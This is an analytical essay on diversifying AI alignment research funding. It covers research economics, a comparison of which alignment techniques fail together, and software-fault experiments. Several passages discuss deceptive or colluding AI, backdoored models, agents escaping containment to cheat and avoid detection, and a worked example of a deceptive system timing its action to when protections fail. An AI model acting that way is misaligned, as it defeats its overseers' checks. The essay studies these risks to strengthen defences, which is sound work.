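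Whether one alignment programme succeeds is unlikely to be independent of whether others do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists shared assumptions, methods and conceptual frameworks among the reasons errors in different papers correlate. It gives the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that an AI system is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be too confident. The paper adds that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so checking projects in pairs may miss the problem.

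### Running approaches in parallel or in sequence

Economists first worked out the case for parallel research while studying weapons development. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a study of the US Air Force for the research institute RAND, concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance sought is large, when it is very unclear which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Under those conditions, the most efficient plan may be to run several projects through the early, cheaper stages and then choose among them.

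The 1961 journal version contains a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) re-examined in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40% chance of turning out well. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes 20 months, while finishing a bad one costs another $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force builds some number of prototypes at once, then finishes one good design, or a bad one if none are good. The last column below adds $1 million for each month, Nelson's illustrative cost of delay.

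| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

A second prototype saves money as well as time, because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. When delay is included, three prototypes are best. These results depend on the designs being independent. If two designs were always both good or both bad, the second prototype would cost $10 million and save no time.

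Scherer pointed out that Nelson had compared only plans in which all the prototypes start together. The Air Force could also build one, test it, and start another only if the first does poorly. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Adding the cost of delay at Nelson's price brings the total to $146.1 million, so three parallel prototypes are still better, though the sequence would be better if delay cost nothing.

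The two methods also work well together. Scherer considered projects that each cost $1,000 and have a 1% chance of success, where one success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the projects must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, and the chance of at least one success is 66%. If the funder can spread them over two years and stop after a success, the best plan has up to 174 projects, 87 in each year, and an 83% chance of success. The funder would often stop after the first year, so the expected number of projects is about 123. Spreading the work over two years was much more profitable than doing it all in one, while a third or fourth year added little. Scherer did not assume that failed projects teach researchers anything. Such learning would strengthen the case for working in stages.

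In these models, larger benefits and greater uncertainty about each project both justify running more projects in parallel, as long as the benefits cover the cost. When each project had a 1% chance of success, no plan made a profit if success was worth $7,500 a year or less. A funder therefore cannot justify an approach that is unlikely to succeed just because nobody knows which approach will work.

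Earlier work by Scherer also found that a funder with several periods should start small. For projects that each have a 5% chance of success, the cheapest six-period schedule that gives a 95% chance of at least one success was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. The later, larger rounds are often unnecessary because an earlier project has already succeeded.

Funding the new alignment programme in stages can make it a better buy than work on the shared cause, reversing the earlier result. Suppose a pilot costs a tenth of the full programme and reveals whether the programme will succeed. The funder always pays for the pilot but pays the other nine-tenths only if the pilot predicts success, which happens one time in five, so the expected cost is 28% of the full price. The programme still removes 5% of the risk on average, which is now about 1.8 times as much per dollar as work on the shared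 cause removes. If the pilot cost more than 37.5% of the full price, work on the shared cause would again be the better buy.

That calculation assumes a perfectly informative pilot. A pilot in alignment is usually an experiment on today's models, and its result may be weak evidence about more capable ones. If programmes pass the pilot but later fail, the funder pays for them too. If programmes that would have succeeded fail the pilot, some of the 5% is lost.

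The atomic bomb programme shows how unreliable early rankings can be. According to Scherer, US authorities initially supported five ways of producing the bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The ranking of these methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the plant less than a year later. The programme is a famous success, though, and Scherer knew of no systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel approaches.

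Most of these calculations assign no value to successes after the first, since one good fighter aircraft or one source of bomb material is enough. Scherer noted that parallel work becomes more attractive when further successes also have value. This applies to alignment if the techniques fail under different conditions and developers can run them together. A funder would then have reason to keep supporting representation engineering after RLHF had succeeded, because it could still work where RLHF fails.

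### The cost of delay and of computing power

Delay also does harm in alignment, but the harm is harder to state in dollars. A technique can prevent only the harm that would occur after developers start using it. If a quarter of the total danger has passed by then, the 5% reduction in the example becomes 3.75%, and if three-quarters has passed, it becomes 1.25%. A funder who expects dangerous systems soon should therefore favor parallel work, even though trying one approach at a time would be cheaper.

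Research on AI also competes for computing power, or compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among safety research, research that makes its models more capable, and services for customers. Extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces the services they get but does not change when more capable models arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but customers wait longer for better models and the company spends longer at each dangerous level.

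In Gan's baseline, the company takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top experts. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays the end of this period by only 4.1 months, partly because total compute doubles every six months. Extra compute for safety can come from capability research or from customers, and the better source depends on what happens after this period. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of the company's compute, finishing early is valuable to them, and it is better to take the extra safety compute from customers. Below that share, some should come from capability research as well.

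These figures depend on judgments about risk that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on assumptions about how quickly safety research pays off. Gan assumes, for instance, that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute it receives, so doubling safety's share of total compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan also models safety knowledge as a single stock, so the model cannot be used to decide how to divide compute between RLHF and representation engineering.

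Gan's work shows why two grants of equal size may have different costs. A programme that needs large training runs uses compute that could have gone to customers or to other safety work, while one that studies small models uses little. If a company donates the compute, that cost will not appear in the grant budget. Gan also finds that safety work should come early relative to customer use, because knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger. This gives funders a reason to start the cheap, exploratory stages of several programmes before anyone knows which programmes developers will need.

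### Why research teams crowd together

So far, we have assumed that one funder chooses all the projects. In practice, research teams choose many of their own, and their rewards can lead them to choose projects that are too similar.

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) model two teams working on the same problem. Each picks a project from a line from 0 to 1, and the closer together the two projects are, the more their results correlate. Projects far from the middle are more unusual and cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it receives its full value. Both teams are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected gains. Given some symmetry conditions on the possible results, the teams choose projects that are closer together than would be best for society.

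The winning team receives more than it contributes. If one team produces a result worth 10 and the other a result worth 9, the first team receives 10, even though society gains only 1 from its participation. It therefore has too little reason to look for something the other team would miss.

In a simple example, two teams compete for a prize, and each can use a familiar approach that succeeds 30% of the time or an unusual one that independently succeeds 15% of the time. If both use the familiar approach, they succeed or fail together. Whenever both teams succeed, they have equal chances of winning the prize. If the first team uses the familiar approach, the second can expect 15% of the prize by copying it and only 12.75% by trying the unusual one. The second team therefore copies, and the chance that anyone solves the problem stays at 30% instead of rising to 40.5%. Most of the benefit of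 trying something different would have gone to the first team, whose expected share would have risen from 15% to 27.75%.

Dasgupta and Maskin reached the same conclusion in a second version, in which each project either succeeds or fails. They no longer assumed risk neutrality or that the winner receives the full social value. Instead, they assumed that all projects cost the same and that the chance of success is highest for the project in the middle and never above one half. In this version, the bias comes from paying teams for successes that duplicate someone else's. If a duplicated success earned no more than a failure, each team's interest would match society's.

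They called their conclusion tentative, although they ended the paper by remarking that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". They also found that when projects are independent, winner-takes-all rewards can make teams take too much risk, because an extreme result is more likely to win. Competition can therefore encourage risky projects as well as imitation. In basic research, they noted, there is sometimes only one right approach and nobody knows which it is. One project's success then means that the others fail, so the projects' results may be negatively correlated.

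A related bias affects the choice of problem. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) considers a fixed number of researchers spread across many problems. Suppose one problem is worth 100 and another is worth 60. One researcher has a 40% chance of solving either, and two working on the same problem have a 60% chance. If both work on the more valuable problem, the expected value is 60. If they split up, it is 64. But the second researcher expects 30 from joining the first, half of the 60, and only 24 from working alone on the other problem, so both choose the more valuable problem.

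In the general model, this crowding occurs when adding researchers raises the chance of discovery by a smaller and smaller proportion as the field fills up. The crowded problems are those with the highest expected return for the effort, so they can be easy problems as well as important ones. In an illustrative calculation, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20% more than the competitive one. The loss can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems after each discovery, since no individual has a reason to leave good problems for later.

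Scientific rewards are less extreme than winner-takes-all. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, examined 1,611 races in structural biology, where a public database shows when separate teams had worked out the structure of the same molecule. The paper that came second received 21% fewer citations than the winner, or 44% of the two papers' combined citations. In a survey, 822 researchers estimated this penalty at 59% on average. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when it was about 3%.

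Splitting credit more evenly does not remove the incentive to copy. A risk-neutral team with an even chance of winning expects half the credit whether the winner takes 56% of it or all of it, so the second team in the example would still choose the familiar approach. An exaggerated fear of losing could push some researchers towards less crowded projects, but in the model in *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the projects with the highest scientific potential attract the most competitors.

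Alignment researchers who publish compete for credit in much the same way, so these findings probably apply partly to them. But two teams that develop different techniques for the same problem may both improve safety, because developers can use one technique as a backup for the other. If credit goes mainly to the first or best technique, researchers have even less reason to work on a useful backup than in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

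The winner-takes-all model fits the incentives of AI companies less well. A company that discovers a way to prevent a catastrophe also protects its rivals and the public, but it cannot charge them all for the benefit. It has more to gain from a technique that also improves its products, as RLHF does by making models more helpful. Hopenhayn and Squintani left out this kind of gap between private and social value to isolate the effect of crowding. For companies, the gap may matter more than the crowding. Data on grants and staffing can show where effort has gone, but not which of these incentives explain why.

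Crowding can also happen without competition for rewards. The AI agents in the experiment by Wen and colleagues shared their findings and code. When the researchers let nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. The researchers suggested a different starting point to each of another nine agents, such as interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, and let them decide how to proceed. This second group explored a wider range of ideas, improved faster and finished with a better score.

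The agents were all copies of the same model, which probably made them more alike than nine human teams would be. The comparison also covers only one problem, with one group of agents in each condition. Still, it suggests that a funder may get more variety by assigning directions than by changing rewards, especially if the teams have the same training and ideas about what will work.

### Does variety raise expected safety?

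People who recommend a varied research portfolio often compare it to an investment portfolio. One objection is that investors diversify to reduce variance and accept a somewhat lower expected return to do so, while a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe wants the largest expected fall in risk and has no reason to give up any of it for a more predictable result. On this argument, if one programme offers the largest expected fall, the funder should support only that programme.

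Variety can increase the expected fall in risk, although the objection is right about variance. Correlation between shares does not change a portfolio's expected return, which is the average of the shares' expected returns, weighted by the amount invested in each. But correlation between protections changes the chance that they fail together, and therefore the expected harm.

Positive correlation between research programmes leaves the expected number of successes unchanged but lowers the chance of at least one, which matters when only the best result counts. Dasgupta and Maskin contrasted this with financial portfolios. Their first result on similarity assumes that neither society nor the teams mind risk, so the loss from choosing similar projects is a loss in expected value.

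Diminishing returns are a second reason to fund several approaches. Suppose a programme's chance of success grows with the square root of its budget, so that doubling the budget raises the chance from 20% to about 28%. If one success is enough, a funder with a second grant of the same size does better to give it to an independent programme, as long as that programme's chance of success is above about 10%. A programme little more than half as promising as the leading one can therefore be the better use of the second grant, even for a funder who cares only about expected value.

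This reply fails when returns are increasing. A technique may be useless until researchers have fully developed it, or a field may need several people before anyone in it makes progress. If one grant gives a programme a 5% chance of success and two grants give it a 20% chance, giving one grant to each of two such programmes yields a chance of just under 10% that at least one succeeds. The funder should then concentrate the money on one programme. Individual researchers often face increasing returns too, because expertise takes years to build, but a field can be diverse even if everyone in it specialises.

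The reply also fails when the variety is superficial. A second programme adds little if it can succeed only when the first does and developers would use only one of the results. It also adds little if its technique fails whenever existing techniques do, however original the research. Even a programme that is distinct in both respects can have too small a chance of success or deployment to justify its cost.

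A small funder also has less reason to diversify its own grants. If it has too little money to cause noticeable diminishing returns in any programme, it should give it all to the one where the next dollar reduces risk most. To find that programme, it has to consider what everyone else is funding. If most of the field's money already goes to techniques that rely on human raters, the best grant may be for a technique that doesn't.

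## Which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions

A funder looking for a technique that works where the usual ones fail has to know which conditions defeat which techniques. Dung and Mai judged how seven techniques would fare under seven failure modes. They knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. They reasoned from how each technique works and from published results, and ran no experiments. They called the analysis exploratory and expected later evidence to change it. They posted the study as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

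### The techniques and the conditions

Four of the techniques fit easily into the way developers already build AI models. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its abilities. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and usually finish with RLHF.

In RLHF, a separate reward model learns to predict human raters' judgements, and its predictions guide training. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements the raters with an AI evaluator that follows a written set of principles. The evaluator and the model it judges can be versions of the same original model. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on the imperfect judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform that supervisor. In experiments it often has, though not on every task.

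Researchers apply representation engineering to a model that has already learned its abilities. They find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept by showing the model related material and recording its response. In a variant called circuit breaking, they train the model so that its internal activity breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful.

The other three techniques depart further from current practice. In debate, training rewards whichever AI system the human judge declares the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for AI assistants to solve. Training then produces a new model that can do alone what the person and the assistants did together, and this model becomes the assistant in the next round. Every ability should therefore come from work that a person supervised. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain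 observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions.

One of the seven failure modes is that developers may be unwilling or unable to pay a technique's safety tax. Another is that AI capabilities may become extreme or grow in sudden jumps. A third is that a system might pretend to share its developers' goals until it could safely act on different ones, and this deception might emerge early in training. A fourth is that several systems might collude, which would undermine any technique that uses one AI system to train or check another.

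When researchers trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code, the models began to behave badly in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Later work traced this to internal activity associated with "evil" characters, which the models had learned in pretraining.

The remaining failure modes affect what a model learns from its training. Judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it, which would make accurate feedback hard to provide. A model may also generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways, for example by learning to be honest only in situations like those in its training.

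This table rearranges Dung and Mai's, in which "fails" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay a safety tax | holds | holds | holds | unclear | holds | fails | fails |
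| Capabilities become extreme or jump | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Deception emerges early | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds | holds |
| AI systems collude | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds | unclear | holds |
| Emergent misalignment | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Judging is no easier than doing | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds | holds |
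| Alignment training generalises dangerously | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails |

RLHF holds up against collusion because its feedback comes from people, and no small group of raters has much influence over it. Debate holds up against deception because, under idealised assumptions, an honest debater can provably win even against a much stronger opponent. Representation engineering fails under early deception because developers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, and by then a deceptive model might be able to mislead anyone trying to read its internal activity. It also fails under dangerous generalisation, since training a model on signals from its own internal activity might make it better at deceiving people instead of more honest. Iterated amplification has a high safety tax because a person has to break down every task, and Dung and Mai knew of no leading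 system built this way.

### Which combinations leave gaps

A condition leaves a gap in a set of techniques if every technique in the set fails under it. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are all cheap and rely on feedback. Five of the seven conditions leave a gap in this set.

| Techniques in use | Conditions under which all of them fail |
|---|---|
| The three cheap feedback techniques | Five: extreme or jumping capabilities, early deception, emergent misalignment, difficult judging, dangerous generalisation |
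| The same three, plus debate | Four: all of the above except early deception |
| The same three, plus representation engineering | Two: early deception, dangerous generalisation |
| The same three, plus Scientist AI | One, marked unclear: extreme or jumping capabilities |
| The same three, plus iterated amplification | One: dangerous generalisation |
| Debate and representation engineering | One: dangerous generalisation |
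| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | None |

The choice of techniques matters more here than their number. Even if the three cheap techniques and debate are all used together, there are four conditions under which none of them holds up. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair that leaves no such gap. Scientist AI is the only technique that holds up under dangerous generalisation. It fails or has an unclear verdict under three other conditions, and representation engineering is the only technique that holds up under all three.

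Some experimental evidence supports the pessimistic view of standard techniques. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a backdoor, which made it behave badly only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks did not remove the backdoor, even together. The researchers had inserted it deliberately, so the experiment shows that these techniques can fail together but not how often such a harmful tendency would arise by itself.

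### What Dung and Mai recommend

Dung and Mai want research to prioritize techniques whose failures correlate weakly with those of the leading techniques, and they want more mature analyses than their own to guide that choice. They also think developers should be more cautious about building and releasing potentially catastrophic systems if the techniques in use turn out to share most of their failure modes.

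They call for much more research on fitting debate into the usual training process, because debate and representation engineering together cover almost all the failure modes. They think the leading AI companies are well placed to do this work because these companies already have the infrastructure. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether a small amount of debate training, during or after pretraining, would stop deception from emerging early. If that training worked, developers could then apply representation engineering as well.

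Dung and Mai favor public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification. Private companies are unlikely to pay a high safety tax because they would risk falling behind, but a publicly funded project with a set mission would not face the same pressure. Dung and Mai consider Scientist AI more tractable because it does not depend on people labelling data and its performance has no obvious limit. Iterated amplification may need a redesign to reduce its cost. They also want political action to make developers more willing and able to pay safety taxes.

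In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada. This funding does more to raise the chance of producing a working technique than the chance that developers will deploy it, because a company that adopted the technique would still have to accept any loss of performance.

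Dung and Mai also name generalisation from alignment training as one of the most pressing research areas, because six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to its failure. Funders could support this research to reduce a shared cause of failure instead of adding another technique. The research could improve techniques that developers already use, so its benefits do not depend on anyone adopting an expensive new one.

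### Where the text and the table disagree

Dung and Mai explain each entry of the table in their text, and in three places the two do not match.

The paper's table lists iterated amplification as robust to deception and collusion, but the text says that AI assistants could reach superhuman ability and might then deceive people or collude across subtasks. The paper later names debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques not potentially vulnerable to early deception, which is consistent with the text but not the table.

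The table lists it as unclear whether Scientist AI fails when capabilities are extreme or jump, but the text describes this as a failure mode. The reasons are that goals might emerge naturally in any sufficiently capable system, and that a superintelligent chatbot without goals could still manipulate people or help someone misuse it.

The third disagreement is about representation engineering. The table and the explanation of its entries both treat dangerous generalisation as a failure mode of the technique, but a later passage implies that deception is its only weakness. That passage is probably a mistake, since Dung and Mai go on to say that all but one technique are prone to dangerous generalisation.

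Replacing the table's entries with these alternatives gives the following numbers of gaps.

| Techniques in use | Gaps by the table | Gaps by the alternative reading |
|---|---|---|
| Three cheap techniques plus debate | 4 | 4 |
| Three cheap techniques plus representation engineering | 2 | 1 |
| Three cheap techniques plus Scientist AI | 1 (unclear) | 1 |
| Three cheap techniques plus iterated amplification | 1 | 2 |
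| Debate and representation engineering | 1 | 0 |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 | 0 |

Scientist AI ranks first or joint first as an addition to the cheap techniques under either reading, and debate ranks last. The order of representation engineering and iterated amplification depends on the reading. Together, representation engineering and Scientist AI leave no gap under either reading.

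The case for iterated amplification is weakened most. Dung and Mai call it promising because it and Scientist AI have the fewest failure modes. But the table lists two failure modes each for iterated amplification and representation engineering, and the text gives iterated amplification four. Representation engineering is also much cheaper, so the analysis gives a funder little reason to prefer iterated amplification.

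### What the count leaves out

Counting gaps treats every condition as equally likely. Suppose early deception is present on 6% of dangerous occasions. Suppose also that extreme capabilities, emergent misalignment and difficult judging are each present on 1%, and that no two of these four conditions occur together. If "fails" means certain failure, adding debate to the cheap techniques removes 6 percentage points of risk, and adding representation engineering removes 3. Debate would then be the better addition, although it leaves twice as many gaps. A funder who ranks debate last is assuming that deception is no more likely than the other three conditions combined.

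Yes-or-no entries also don't show how often a technique fails when a condition is present. Dung and Mai note that sufficiently advanced interpretability might recognise a deceptive model, although nobody can guarantee it. If representation engineering caught deception in 40% of the cases that all the cheap techniques missed, adding it would remove 40% of the remaining risk of undetected deception, but the table would still show a gap.

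The number of shared failure modes also depends on how the conditions are divided. The capabilities row combines extreme levels with sudden jumps, and RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are vulnerable to different parts of it. RLHF breaks down at very high levels of capability because people can no longer judge the outputs, but the speed of progress has little effect on it. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are designed to cope with high levels, but a sudden jump could leave today's models too weak to supervise tomorrow's. If the row were split in two, the three techniques would share four failure modes instead of five. They could partly compensate for one another's weaknesses if capabilities grew gradually, but all three would still fail after a jump to far beyond human level.

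Other rows overlap. RLHF fails at extreme capabilities for much the same reason it fails when judging is difficult, so those two entries partly reflect one cause. A model that behaves well only in training is an example of dangerous generalisation, and from the outside it may look the same as a deceptive model. Progress on one underlying problem might therefore close several gaps.

The list of conditions is also incomplete. Dung and Mai note that every technique depends on people who write code and on physical devices, both of which can fail. Adding a row for such failures would create a gap in every combination, including representation engineering with Scientist AI. Dung and Mai also chose conditions that could affect a wide range of techniques and left out more specific weaknesses. For instance, representation engineering may fail if dangerous behaviour does not correspond to any stable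 pattern of internal activity.

Unknown failure conditions probably matter most for new techniques. Developers have used RLHF for years, so researchers have had many chances to find its faults. The techniques with the fewest listed failure modes include two that nobody has tried at full scale. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA in July and called it essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. Some of Scientist AI's apparent strength may therefore reflect a lack of testing, and a funder should expect its list of failure modes to grow.

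Conditions can also occur together. No single condition makes both representation engineering and Scientist AI fail, but the pair gives no protection if developers refuse to accept the safety tax and models are also deceptive. In that case, nobody uses Scientist AI and representation engineering fails. Dung and Mai expect private companies to be unwilling to accept the tax, so the first condition may already hold. If companies use only techniques that clearly have a low safety tax, they are left with representation engineering and the low-tax feedback techniques, all of which would fail under either early deception or dangerous generalisation. Adding debate, if its safety tax proved acceptable, would protect against deception but not dangerous generalisation.

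The safety tax condition also differs from the others because it means that developers don't use the technique, whereas the others describe how a technique in use might fail. A technique that developers have declined to use gives nobody false confidence, and a government could change the outcome by requiring it or paying for it. The tax therefore belongs in the estimate of whether developers will deploy a technique, separate from its conditional failure probability. Without the safety tax row, Scientist AI has no definite failure modes in the table, iterated amplification has one and representation engineering still has two.

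Some techniques are missing altogether. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic data to a model's pretraining data. The method needs no new algorithms or architectures, seems to reduce general capabilities only slightly, and complements later alignment training. Because it acts before the cheap feedback techniques, it might help with early deception or with the "evil" characters behind emergent misalignment, though it would still depend on how the model generalises. If it did help, a funder could close some gaps without paying for a radically different kind of AI system.

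### Whether the techniques can work together

Two techniques can cover each other's gaps only if a developer can use both. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering combine fairly easily. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to combine with these because they are meant to teach abilities and alignment together, whereas current models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. If a developer had to choose between debate and representation engineering, the system would have all the failure modes of the chosen technique, at least five for debate or two for representation engineering.

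Scientist AI would need new training methods and perhaps new architectures, and Dung and Mai think learning whether it can fit into the usual process will take substantial experimental work. Using it as a guardrail may avoid much of this difficulty. In *AI Safety* (2026), the central part of Scientist AI, the Predictor, supervises other systems from outside. For example, when an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, the Predictor estimates the likely consequences. A developer could therefore apply representation engineering to the agent and use Scientist AI to check its actions, without merging the two training methods.

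This arrangement might also reduce the safety tax, since the developer could keep its usual model. It would still have to pay for the Predictor and lose any useful actions the guardrail wrongly blocked. But the entries in the table would not mean quite the same thing for a guardrail. Scientist AI holds up against deception because a system without goals has no reason to deceive. As a guardrail, it would be checking an agent that may well have goals and could try to mislead it.

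*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a formal argument for the Predictor's safety. The Predictor's training data would separate facts from claims, so that a company's statement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company said so. Training would reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed body of data and never for the effects of its answers on the world. The guardrail would withhold an answer if its predicted risk of harm exceeded the risk of staying silent by too much.

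The main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place. Group all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and C the largest factor by which training can raise that share. Then

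P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. These are arguments about plausibility, and nobody has measured either quantity in a working system. The method for sorting facts from claims is only a list of requirements so far, and outside testing could not easily confirm that training never rewarded the Predictor for its effects on the world.

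Under these assumptions, the theorem supports the view that Scientist AI would hold up against deception, but it does not settle the unclear entries in the table. The argument covers a single Predictor and leaves interactions between several for future work, so whether Predictors could collude remains an open question. It also excludes deliberate misuse, queries designed to trick the Predictor, and the safety of agents built around it. These are some of the main reasons to worry about Scientist AI at high capability levels.

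The entry for dangerous generalisation matters even more, because Scientist AI is the only technique that holds up in that row. Dung and Mai give it this rating because it does not rely on alignment training. However, Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor's ability to distinguish facts from claims will carry over to subjects where the data contain few directly established facts, and they say that experiments must check this. If it did not carry over, the guardrail could underestimate harm in those subjects. This would be a different problem from a model learning to be honest only in training, but it would still be a failure to generalise. If the entry were "unclear", no technique in the table would definitely withstand dangerous generalisation, and the only pair without a gap would have a possible one. This strengthens the case for funding research on generalisation itself.

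### Deception as a shared cause

A deceptive AI system could make protections fail together even if their faults were independent, because it might wait to act until all of them were faulty. Most shared causes of failure in engineering, such as humidity in a room of gas detectors, occur regardless of whether the protections are already faulty.

Suppose two protections each fail on 10% of occasions, independently of each other. A system that attempts something harmful on a randomly chosen occasion has a 1% chance of getting past both. If the system can instead tell when each protection is failing and can wait through 500 separate occasions, the chance that both fail on at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Adding a third independent protection that fails half the time would lower the risk from 1% to 0.5% in the first case, but only from about 99% to about 92% in the second.

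A possible reply is that the system would not know about every protection and could not easily find out without setting off an alarm. In the example, suppose it knows about the first two protections but not the third. It waits until both known protections fail and then acts. The third still catches it at its usual rate of half the time, because the system cannot time its action around a protection it does not know about. Some protections also limit what a system can do, for instance by restricting its memory or computing power, which makes the others harder to defeat.

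This reply works better for monitors and access controls than for the techniques in Dung and Mai's table. Developers apply RLHF and the other training techniques before deploying a system. If the system has hidden harmful goals after training, the training has failed, whether or not the system knew about it. A deceptive system also wouldn't need to know which techniques were being used, because it could satisfy RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation by behaving well whenever it might be observed.

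Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because researchers publish their methods and models learn from published text. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when people are evaluating them, and perhaps when they are in training, and can change their behaviour accordingly. Keeping a protection secret also prevents outside researchers from finding its faults. Still, the reply has some force even if a system is not completely ignorant. A system that merely suspects there is a protection it does not know about may keep behaving well, and people are safer while that uncertainty lasts.

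Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. These incidents suggest that a funder should consider deception and collusion together, although they do not show that deception emerges early in training, which is the condition in the table.

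That weakens the case for combining debate with representation engineering. According to the table, debate covers early deception and representation engineering covers collusion. But two debaters hiding the same goal have a reason to collude, and if they do, debate fails because of the collusion and representation engineering fails because of the deception. The pair would then have a second gap besides dangerous generalisation. Training the debaters in different ways might make a shared goal less likely, and research on the combination should test this.

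Deception also changes how a funder should estimate a new technique's conditional failure probability. Tests on ordinary mistakes could make the technique look far more reliable than it would be against a system trying to get past it. A better estimate would come from giving a capable model the goal of defeating all the protections at once, along with a realistic amount of information about them, and measuring how much the new technique reduces the model's success rate.

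## Experiments on whether independently written programs fail independently

Dung and Mai used reasoning to judge which techniques would fail together, but software engineers have studied a similar question by experiment. In N-version programming, several teams each write their own version of a program from a shared specification of what it must do. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer, so a fault in one of three versions does no harm if the other two are right. Three copies of a single program would not help because they would all have the same faults.

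The case for the method depends on independence. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

### The 1986 experiment

To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check simulated radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all used the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs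 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Shared teaching does not explain these shared failures, because the common faults all involved programs from both universities.

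Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computer rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases. In another shared fault, students checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered that the angle between them can be zero but forgot that it can be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry. They did not think any shared fault came from the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

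Some supporters of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined development process would have given a different result. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that these critics had not tested for independence in their own experiments. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were dependent. Knight and Leveson added that programs sometimes failed together because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Comparing how two protections work may therefore not be enough to show whether they fail together.

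### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

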